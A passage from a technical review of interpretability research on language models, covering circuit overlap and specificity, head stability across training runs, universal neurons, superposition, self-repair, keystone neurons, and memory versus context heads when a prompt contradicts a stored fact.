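Suppose a model loses 60 percentage points on addition when the addition circuit is removed, and an average of 58 points on addition when another task's circuit is removed instead. The gap is only 2 points, so the addition circuit is important but not specific to addition. The table shows the results for two kinds of unit, where consistency is the median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit.

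| Units | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and layers, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. The circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 whole feed-forward layers and three attention heads appeared in all six circuits. One of those heads attended mainly to the start-of-text marker, whatever the task.

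Neurons were specific, since removing a task's own neurons hurt that task much more than removing another task's neurons did. But they were not consistent, since most of them changed from one example to the next. Chen and colleagues also found that knowledge neurons differed between wordings of the same fact. Units small enough to be specific may be too small to be consistent, at least with current search methods. In Gemma 2 2B, learned features were as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

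The components found also depend on the method used. When Li and Subramani used two attribution methods to find heads and layers for the same task, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.23, which is less than the overlap between circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks. The second method gave a larger specificity gap for heads and layers, but it was still only 5.4 points.

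Li and Subramani argue that neither Merullo and colleagues nor Mondorf and colleagues distinguished a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This objection is strongest for whole feed-forward layers, which Merullo and colleagues left out of their comparison. Merullo and colleagues also identified what the shared heads did on each task, and the greater-than circuit shows that not every task needs those heads. Mondorf and colleagues tested what each circuit could do on other operations, which is better evidence than overlap between circuits. But every operation in their study edits a string, so the study can't show how specific the circuits would be in a model with a wider range of abilities.

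Low overlap can mislead too, because much of the apparent difference between circuits can come from noise in the search rather than from the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports repeated searches in five Pythia models under five input conditions. Of the connections found under only one condition, 87–93% appeared in just one of three searches. The connections common to all five conditions were much more stable. With those connections alone, the probability of the right answer was 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability with the full circuit.

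But circuits can show real differences even within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different versions of the same task, such as prompts with more people in them. A circuit that worked on one version often failed on another. The median overlap in connections was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that each worked on the other's version, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did. These figures are so close that overlap alone could hardly predict whether a circuit would work on another version.

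According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small reuses its circuit for indirect object identification when the prompt changes, but with additional connections.

### Shared heads with different effects

Some of the heads that a model reuses across prompts seem to represent the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares ways of prompting a model to do the same task, such as giving it an instruction. On average, 73% of the heads that represented a task were the same across prompting styles, and these shared heads produced the same output. The model often used different heads for unrelated tasks, and when it used the same head for two tasks, the head's output often differed.

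Even heads that appear specific to one relation may be partly general. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies heads that make a model follow the information in its prompt. Searches on different relations found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a core of heads that also worked for other kinds of relation.

A shared head can also affect the rest of the network differently when the task changes. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave five models prompts that listed the one-way connections between three points, A, B and C. In one task, the models had to say whether a path led from A through B to C, and in the other, whether A connected directly to C. The researchers then slightly changed one head's output and measured how later heads responded.

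Mohapatra and Bassett found that changing only the instruction in Falcon-H1-1.5B more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on their scale, and changed its influence on another head from −0.0145 to almost zero. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they kept the written instruction the same and added a vector for a different task to the residual stream. The models then answered about a different connection, and the same heads responded to that connection instead.

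These heads could still have one function, because a head that passes on whichever fact the task requires would respond to different facts in different tasks. But an engineer can't predict from a list of shared heads how adjusting a head to improve one task will affect another.

### When a different head takes over

The same attention head can have different effects in different tasks, and the head that performs a given role can also change during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used up to 154 snapshots of each model, taken across 300 billion tokens of training text.

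In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model also had successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Its main successor head, in layer 5, lost this behaviour near the end of training, as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed during these changes. Some induction heads similarly turn into function-vector heads.

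To find out whether the method for indirect object identification had changed, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads that filled each role at each snapshot. For each step in the circuit, they then calculated

share = effect of ablating the heads in that role ÷ effect of ablating everything that could influence the step

For example, if ablating the S-inhibition heads lowers the preference for "Mary" by 3, and ablating all the components that could influence the name movers lowers it by 5, the share is 60%. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed roughly constant, generally above 50% and above 70% for the last step. Larger Pythia models also had high shares.

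This is good evidence that the roles are more stable than the heads. But with shares of 50–70%, other components still do much of each step, and their methods could have changed undetected. The circuits also differed in which heads they used and how those heads worked. Pythia 160M did not use duplicate-token heads, while the larger models did. Pythia models had heads that helped by lowering the probability of the wrong name, while similar heads in GPT-2 small lower the probability of the right one. All the Pythia models learned from the same data. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of methods.

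### The same role in separate training runs

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) found that the starting weights in a model's attention and feed-forward layers don't determine which heads become induction heads. They trained a model with 144 heads three times with the same random starting weights in those layers, changing only the tokenizer, the starting vectors for tokens and the order of the data. All three runs produced induction heads, 12 in total, but no head became an induction head in more than one run.

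Induction heads mostly stayed in place when a model that already had an induction circuit was retrained. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model on English text, reset everything tied to its vocabulary, and trained it again three times on new text. The sets of induction heads in the three runs had an average overlap of 0.83.

The trained model also learned faster than one that started from random weights. To see whether the induction circuit was responsible, the researchers copied parts of the trained model into a random one. They compared perplexity after training on another 30 million words:

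| What the random model received | Share of the full advantage |
|---|---|
| The first layer | 14% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% |
| The first layer and six random heads | 37% |
| The first layer and the six circuit heads | 79% |
| An induction circuit built by hand | 102% |
| The whole trained model, except its vocabulary | 100% |

The hand-built circuit contained a few statistics measured from the trained model but none of its weights, and it worked as well as the whole trained model. This is some of the strongest evidence that induction is a module, because researchers could build the circuit from a description and install it in another network.

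The six circuit heads depend on the first layer, however, and without it they gave only 15% of the advantage. The feed-forward part of that layer adds a nearly constant vector to the residual stream, and the previous-token head needs this vector to find the position before the current one. Fittschen and colleagues found that setting the feed-forward output to zero stopped both the previous-token head and an induction head from working, while replacing it with its average preserved both heads' attention patterns.

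The advantage was also temporary, shrinking once the random model had formed its own induction circuit, after about 15 to 30 million words. This agrees with Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads form early in every model with at least two layers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines previous-token heads in Pythia models trained from several random starts, and reports that attention to the previous token developed earlier and more steeply in larger models and reached a higher peak.

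Induction heads are easy to recognise, so they may recur more than other heads do. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in small GPT-style models. They used 26 designs and trained most of them 50 times from different random weights. For each head, they looked for the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention pattern, and averaged these similarities:

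stability = average, over the other models, of the highest similarity to any head in the same layer

In one eight-layer design, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and allowing matches in any layer made little difference. This middle-layer dip in stability was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, made the dip smaller and had almost no effect on performance.

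The stability score is an average similarity, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. It also compares only where heads attend. Two heads that both attend mostly to the first token would get a high score even if they added different information to the residual stream. Still, the low scores in the middle layers are a reason to be cautious about circuits mapped in just one model. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more similar across training runs than the heads were, which may explain why models with different heads make similar predictions.

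### Universal neurons

Fewer neurons than heads seem to have a clear counterpart in other models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 medium models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and looked for pairs of neurons in different models that were active on the same tokens.

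With so many neurons to choose from, some pairs will match fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline, which was the best match with random mixtures of a layer's neurons:

excess correlation = average, over the other models, of (best match with a neuron − best match with a random mixture)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Excess correlation is the neuron's average correlation with its best match in each of four other models, minus the average baseline. For example, if the best matches have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and the baseline is 0.2 each time, the excess correlation is 0.6. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.27%) met this standard, compared with 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

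These figures are low even though the models differed only in their random starting weights. The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and a lower one would give a higher share. Neurons above the cut-off usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that ablating them significantly increased the model's loss.

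This comparison also bears on knowledge neurons, although it wasn't designed to find them. If every model developed its own neuron for Ireland's capital, those neurons should be active on the same passages, and the comparison should match them wherever they were in the network. At most a few percent of neurons could be like these, and the examples that Gurnee and colleagues describe mostly respond to general features of text instead of particular facts. But because the comparison matches individual neurons, it would miss a fact that every model stores across a group of neurons if each model distributes the fact differently within the group.

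## Does a single neuron or head have one job, and can the model do without it?

A single neuron or head often has more than one job, and the model can often do those jobs without it. If a model spreads a fact across a group of neurons, for example, each neuron in the group probably helps with other facts too. Yet many experiments rely on the assumption that a neuron or head has one job and that the model needs it to do that job.

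### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as being in French or mentioning Dublin. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how small networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition.

Suppose that three features have to fit into a vector of two numbers. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. If the features are equally common and equally important, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between the directions:

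- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network represents a text by adding up the directions of the features present in it. To read a feature back, it multiplies the resulting vector by that feature's direction and sets any negative result to zero.

| Features present | Vector | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
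| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes back perfectly, because its interference with the others is negative and the last step removes that interference. Two features together come back at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning usually absent. If each feature is present with 5% probability, independently of the others, two or more occur together only about 0.7% of the time.

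In this arrangement, each feature gets two-thirds of a dimension. Neither of the two numbers has a clear meaning by itself, since a value of −0.5 for the first number could come from feature 2 or feature 3.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to fit five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

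These networks are tiny, and Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how much of this applies to real models. Sharing also has limits. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites Adler and Shavit's proof that, for some families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated phrases

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found evidence of superposition in Pythia models. They looked for neurons that respond to a compound such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases.

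One neuron in Pythia 70M responded to both "prime factors" and the beginning of "International Covenant", but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on parts of German words starting with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have misunderstood the neuron. Geva and colleagues judged each neuron by the 25 passages that activated it most, so their average of 3.6 patterns per neuron may be an underestimate.

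A model can still recognise a phrase by combining several such neurons. Suppose three neurons all respond to "social security", and each also responds to many other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. If each response counts as 1, their total is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. In a real model, Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three neurons and separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word pairs they observed. Two-word phrases suit this method because only one can end at any token, so they never interfere with each other.

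Other neurons do seem to have one job. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only in French text, Go code, or US patent documents. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in Pythia 70M and hardly affected other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, so at least a larger model can do almost as well without a neuron that has one job.

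Even for these neurons, it is hard to prove that each has only one job. The French neuron also responded to French names in text written in other languages, and a random sample of text could easily miss a rare second use.

There is less evidence about attention heads. The best example of heads with more than one job is the pair of induction heads in GPT-2 small that copy repeated tokens and also help mark a name's position in indirect object identification. Some heads also score highly on measures of both induction and function vectors, but these scores do not show that a head does two separate jobs.

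### Learned features and whether they last

If features are directions shared across many neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

layer's output ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

Each f is a learned feature, and each a is its strength on the current token. The number of active features, k, is usually below 500. The transcoders behind attribution graphs also use learned features. Training models whose neurons each have one meaning would be a more direct solution, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reports that this has proved difficult.

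One serious objection is that a feature found at one layer may not last beyond the next. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2, and some pairs of layers reached −0.4. If two contributions are equally long, a similarity of −0.4 means the second cancels 40% of the first.

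This happens without any ablation. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The correction cancelled some directions and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the following layers remove the unsuitable ones. A sparse autoencoder applied to a single layer would not distinguish features that last from those the next layer removes.

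This is a strong objection to assuming that the model goes on to use every learned feature. But Patrawala and colleagues compared whole contributions, which doesn't show how many individual features disappear. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. The objection isn't a reason to return to neurons either, because the next layer can cancel a neuron's output just as easily. Patrawala and colleagues argue that transcoders have an advantage here, especially those that span several layers.

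### Spare induction heads

The model may also have several units for the same job. In their small network for matching characters to labels, Singh and colleagues found that all eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. Removing only the strongest head lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single head had almost no effect.

They then switched off every head in the layer except one. The strongest head on its own was 98% accurate, about the same as the other seven together. Among the weaker heads, those with a stronger induction pattern did better on their own. So removing one head at a time had made several useful heads look unimportant.

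A model can still give the right answer after losing a head that contributed to it. Suppose three heads add 3, 2 and 1 to the logit of the correct label, and nothing favours the wrong one. The correct label leads by 6. Removing any one head leaves a lead of at least 3, so the model still gives the right answer.

Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the beginning. Each of the eight heads could learn the task almost perfectly on its own, though more slowly than the full set. The extra heads apparently help the network learn faster, even though one head is enough to do the task.

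The network is small and does only one task, but the result shows that redundancy doesn't require any reaction to damage, because the other heads were already doing the job.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a model sometimes change their behaviour when researchers remove an earlier part. In an early example, backup heads in GPT-2 small start moving names when the usual name-mover heads are missing. *The Hydra Effect* describes similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, even though it was trained without dropout. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was one theory for why GPT-2 small has backup heads.

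The experiment removed whole layers one at a time on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. When an attention layer in the middle of the network was removed, later layers made up for about 70% of the effect. Part of this compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and the rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer but now lowered it less. This weaker suppression fits Ahmad and colleagues' argument that ablation can reduce suppression that was already there.

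Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They first calculated a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through any later component. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

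For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the head's direct contribution.

Researchers have found that when a head is removed, the rest of the model often compensates, which is called self-repair. They found it in models of several sizes and families, mostly for heads in later layers. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

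Some of this repair happens because the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before computing the logits. The output of a head that supports the right answer often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. For example, if the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of this, and removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller, then the new logit is 9.5/0.98, or about 9.7. The logit falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

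A few neurons in the last feed-forward layer do much of the remaining repair. That layer has 11,008 neurons in Llama 7B, but for one head, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons do not seem to be dedicated to repair, however. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

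The name "backup head" is also misleading. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. They also did this when given the residual stream that the usual name movers receive. Both groups may respond to the same signal that a name needs moving, which the usual name movers normally remove after moving the name. By contrast, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair, though Rushing and Nanda describe this as anecdotal.

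### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Knowledge neurons can substitute for one another too. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, describe a hypothetical fact with ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, has little effect, but suppressing all five greatly lowers the probability of the answer. They call such neurons degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job.

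The two sets don't have to be interchangeable. One might also help the model express a second fact, and the other a third, so deleting either could impair the model's ability to express other facts. To keep the search manageable, Chen and colleagues looked only for pairs of single neurons. They selected pairs in which removing either neuron had little effect but removing both had a large one, so finding these pairs is not independent evidence that each neuron stores the fact.

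*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) grouped knowledge neurons into sets of any size, based on the strength of the connections between them, and kept each set that could support the answer on its own. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's sets lowered the probability of the answer by 9.32% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%.

For facts with exactly two groups, suppressing one lowered the probability by 7.9% and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. If the effects had simply added up, the second figure would have been about 16%. This fits the idea that either group is enough. But two groups that each supply half of the push towards the answer could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose that the log-odds of "Dublin" are 4 and each group supplies 2 of this:

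| Groups active | Log-odds | Probability of "Dublin" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0.98 | – |
| One | 2 | 0.88 | 10% |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 | 49% |

This alternative works only if the model starts out confident, but Chen and colleagues report average relative changes, which do not include the starting probability. Changes in log-odds would help separate the two explanations. In either case, testing one group at a time would greatly understate what the groups contribute together.

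### What an ablation can establish

If removing a head doesn't change the model's output, the head may be idle, another head may duplicate it, or later layers may compensate for its loss (self-repair). If the head had a large direct effect on the output before removal, but removing it changes the output only slightly, that points to self-repair. Removing heads in groups or leaving only one head active can expose duplicates.

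Similarly, the top induction heads in large models may contribute to few-shot tasks when they are present, even though Yin and Steinhardt found that the models could do many of these tasks without them.

A large effect doesn't show that a unit is dedicated to one job either, because the model might need that unit for everything.

### Keystone neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found very small sets of units that a model seems to need for everything. They ran each model on four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and looked for units that were among the most active on all four. They then zeroed more and more of the top-ranked units until the model failed. They call these units keystone neurons, but they count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers, so many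 of the units are not neurons in the usual sense.

The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and perplexity on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Model | Units removed | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | None | 71.3% | 11.8 |
| | 90 keystone units | 0% | 522 |
| | 90 random units | 70.6% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 82.1% | 15.7 |
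| | 126 keystone units | 0% | 19.5 |
| | 126 random units | 82.4% | 17.2 |

Accuracy also fell to zero on tests of mathematics, programming and multilingual reasoning. In Llama, the 90 units were only 0.0072% of the total. Searches with five different groups of prompts found almost the same units, with an average overlap of 97%. Replacing the units' values with their averages was as damaging as setting them to zero, which suggests that the model depends on how these values change from token to token.

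Random guessing on MMLU would score about 25%, so the zeros suggest that the models had stopped giving valid answers, not necessarily that they had lost all their knowledge. Qwen's perplexity rose only modestly, so it could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Random removal sometimes did damage too, lowering Qwen's accuracy in mathematics from 94% to 64%.

Even so, the results set a limit on how much damage self-repair can undo. They also show that a large ablation effect can be misleading, since testing only Irish facts or only programming would make the 90 units in Llama look essential for that subject in particular. Keystone units are reused as widely as any component could be, but they fail the specificity test, and Ji and colleagues do not identify what any of them computes.

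The damage also comes from removing many units together. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), which examines a similar set of critical neurons in several models, reports that masking any one of them had very little effect. As more neurons were masked, performance stayed near normal until their number passed a threshold, then collapsed.

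## What happens when the prompt contradicts a stored fact?

When a prompt states something false, a model can either recall the correct fact from its training or copy the false one from the prompt. Given "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", recall would produce "Warsaw" and copying would produce "London". If recall and copying depend on separate components, researchers should be able to weaken one and leave the other intact.

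Most experiments on such conflicts concern attention heads. A memory head pushes the model towards the answer it learned in training, and a context head pushes it towards the answer in the prompt. These labels describe how a head affects the model's answer when the two conflict, and they don't imply that the head stores a fact or performs induction.

### Scaling a single head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, combined 248 countries with false capitals to make about 63,000 prompts. GPT-2 and Pythia models gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the training data. They were also less likely to replace the true capital with a common city, such as Beijing, than with an obscure one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia.

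For each head in the larger models, Yu and colleagues then calculated

preference = what the head adds to the logit of "Warsaw" − what it adds to the logit of "London"

In one experiment on Pythia 1.4B, researchers picked one memory head and one context head with strong effects and multiplied each head's values by a constant. The model originally gave the true capital 43% of the time and the false one from the prompt 26% of the time. Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 lowered the first figure to 4% and raised the second to 86.2%.

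A single head can therefore determine the answer on most of these prompts. But a negative factor makes a head that normally adds 2 to the logit of "Warsaw" subtract 1.4 instead. The experiment therefore shows that the head can block the true answer, but doesn't establish that the model normally gets the answer from it.

Making the model ignore the prompt was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of true answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, because feed-forward layers also contribute to recall.

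The memory head also seems specific to geography. Its output weights promote many place names, and the same scaling failed on CounterFact, which covers a wider range of facts. Both true and false answers became less common there, and the model gave more answers that were neither.

### Suppressing the copied answer

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false answer 96% of the time. The logits of the true and false answers began to separate after about the fifth of the model's 12 layers, and attention layers contributed more to the gap than feed-forward layers.

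Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total effect against the false answer. Surprisingly, they did this by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, not by promoting "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention from the last token to "Google" by 5. This changed only 2 of the model's 33,264 attention values, but true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, changing three values raised true answers from 30% to 50%.

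These heads are not specialised for facts. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), both lower the logit of a token that the model is about to repeat from its prompt. They are also the negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the heads suppress copying whether or not the copied answer is true. The researchers replaced the false statement in the prompt with a true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads opposed only false answers, strengthening them should do no harm here. But GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by 5, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by 10.

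Lowering the logit of "Google" doesn't explain where "Apple" comes from. The model could often copy the true answer from the prompt, since the subject contained it in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 71% of the time on these prompts and 23% of the time on the others. The difference was much smaller in Pythia 6.9B, which apparently recalled more of the answers.

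Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another way to separate recall from copying. They turned the repeated sentence into a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", and kept only the facts that the model knew. These are the results for GPT-2 small on 4,329 prompts:

| Attention to the false answer | True answers | False answers | Other answers |
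|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 5 in the two heads | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The change almost eliminated copying of the false answer, but true answers replaced only about 30% of the false answers it removed. Suppressing copying therefore stops it from overriding recall but doesn't strengthen recall, which in a small model is often too weak to determine the answer.

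### Are the context heads induction heads?

Ortu and colleagues attribute the copying to induction heads, citing earlier research. But they selected heads by each head's effect on the two answers, as Yu and colleagues did, not by its induction score, which measures attention on repeated random tokens.

In the iPhone prompt, "Google" follows an earlier "by", and the prompt ends with another "by". Any head that attends to "Google" and promotes it is therefore behaving like an induction head on this prompt. The four heads that did this most strongly were in layers 9 and 10, and three of them are name-mover heads from the circuit for indirect object identification. Two heads in layer 7 also contributed. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) lists one of these two, head 10, among the heads with high induction scores. The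 four strongest heads are not on that list, but it covers only some of the model's heads.

Literal induction explains the false-capital prompt less well. The prompt ends in a colon, and the only earlier colon comes before "What", so an induction head that matches single tokens would promote "What" instead of "London". It could promote "London" only if the model first repeated "The capital of Poland is". A head that promotes "London" immediately must use a looser match, perhaps between the meanings of the question and the statement. The concept induction heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* might work in a similar way, and a test on random tokens could easily miss them.

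The wording experiment also suggests that literal repetition matters. GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 5% of Dotsinski and colleagues' prompts when the prompt repeated the sentence and 50% when the prompt asked a question. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

In larger models, whether induction heads retrieve information from the prompt seems to depend on the model family. *HeadMem* (2026) identifies heads that find relevant information in long prompts, though none of its prompts contradicted a stored fact. In Llama, these heads had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. Across all 1,024 heads, the induction score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the measure used to identify them. The correlation was only 0.45 in Mistral. In Qwen2.5, the heads attended to the matching word itself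 rather than to the word after it, so they found information in the prompt without the standard induction pattern.

### Heads that change sides

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, proposed that memory heads and context heads may have mutually exclusive roles. They used patching on false-capital prompts to score each head's effect, then removed the heads that most opposed the answer they wanted. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, in percent:

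| Heads removed | True capital | False capital | True language | False language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 53.7 | 18.8 | 80.3 |
| Context heads | 98.1 | 1.2 | 73.7 | 17.8 |
| Memory heads | 1.6 | 97.4 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

Removing either group had the intended effect, and heads chosen using facts about capitals also worked for official languages. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes between heads that retrieve information from the prompt and heads that store facts about entities. Its first group includes heads that process instructions, so it covers more than copying.

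Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, argue that the same heads contribute to both recall and copying. They compared prompts with no false statement, prompts with one false sentence, and prompts with a fluent passage of invented evidence. In a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters, they removed one head at a time and measured the change in the probability of each answer. These are the four heads whose removal most helped the false answer when the prompt had one false sentence:

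| Head removed | False answer, one sentence | False answer, passage | True answer, one sentence | True answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

All four heads supported the true answer when the prompt contained one false sentence, but two of them supported the false answer when it contained a passage. A label given to a head based on one kind of prompt can therefore be wrong for another.

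Removing several heads at once was also unreliable. On prompts with a passage, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that removing earlier heads changes the input to later heads, and so changes what they do.

The reversals are strong evidence against giving heads fixed labels, but they don't prove that one head performs both recall and copying. A head that always copies what it attends to could also switch between promoting the stored answer and the prompt's answer if earlier layers changed which words it attends to.

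To show that one head could do both, Li and colleagues constructed a transformer with two layers and one head in each. The head in layer 1 is a previous-token head. The head in layer 2 can attend either to the word that induction picks out or to the subject of a stored fact. It copies ordinary words, but converts a subject into the associated answer. The model answers from memory if

e^(attention score for the subject) × strength of recall > e^(attention score for the match) × strength of copying

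Suppose the subject has an attention score of 1 and recall has a strength of 3, while the match has a score of 2 and copying has a strength of 1. The left side is then 8.2 and the right side is 7.4, so the model narrowly favours memory. If the strength of recall falls to 2, the left side drops to 5.4 and the model copies from the prompt instead.

Now suppose that copying dominates. Removing either head would weaken copying, so both would look like context heads. But removing only the head in layer 1 stops the head in layer 2 from doing induction, and it recalls the fact instead. Removing both heads eliminates recall as well as copying.

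This model is only an illustration. Li and colleagues proved that training can produce the head in layer 2, but they made simplifying assumptions and started with layer 1 already working. Still, a similar overlap could exist in larger models, since some heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J seem to store facts in their own weights.

### Larger models and other wordings

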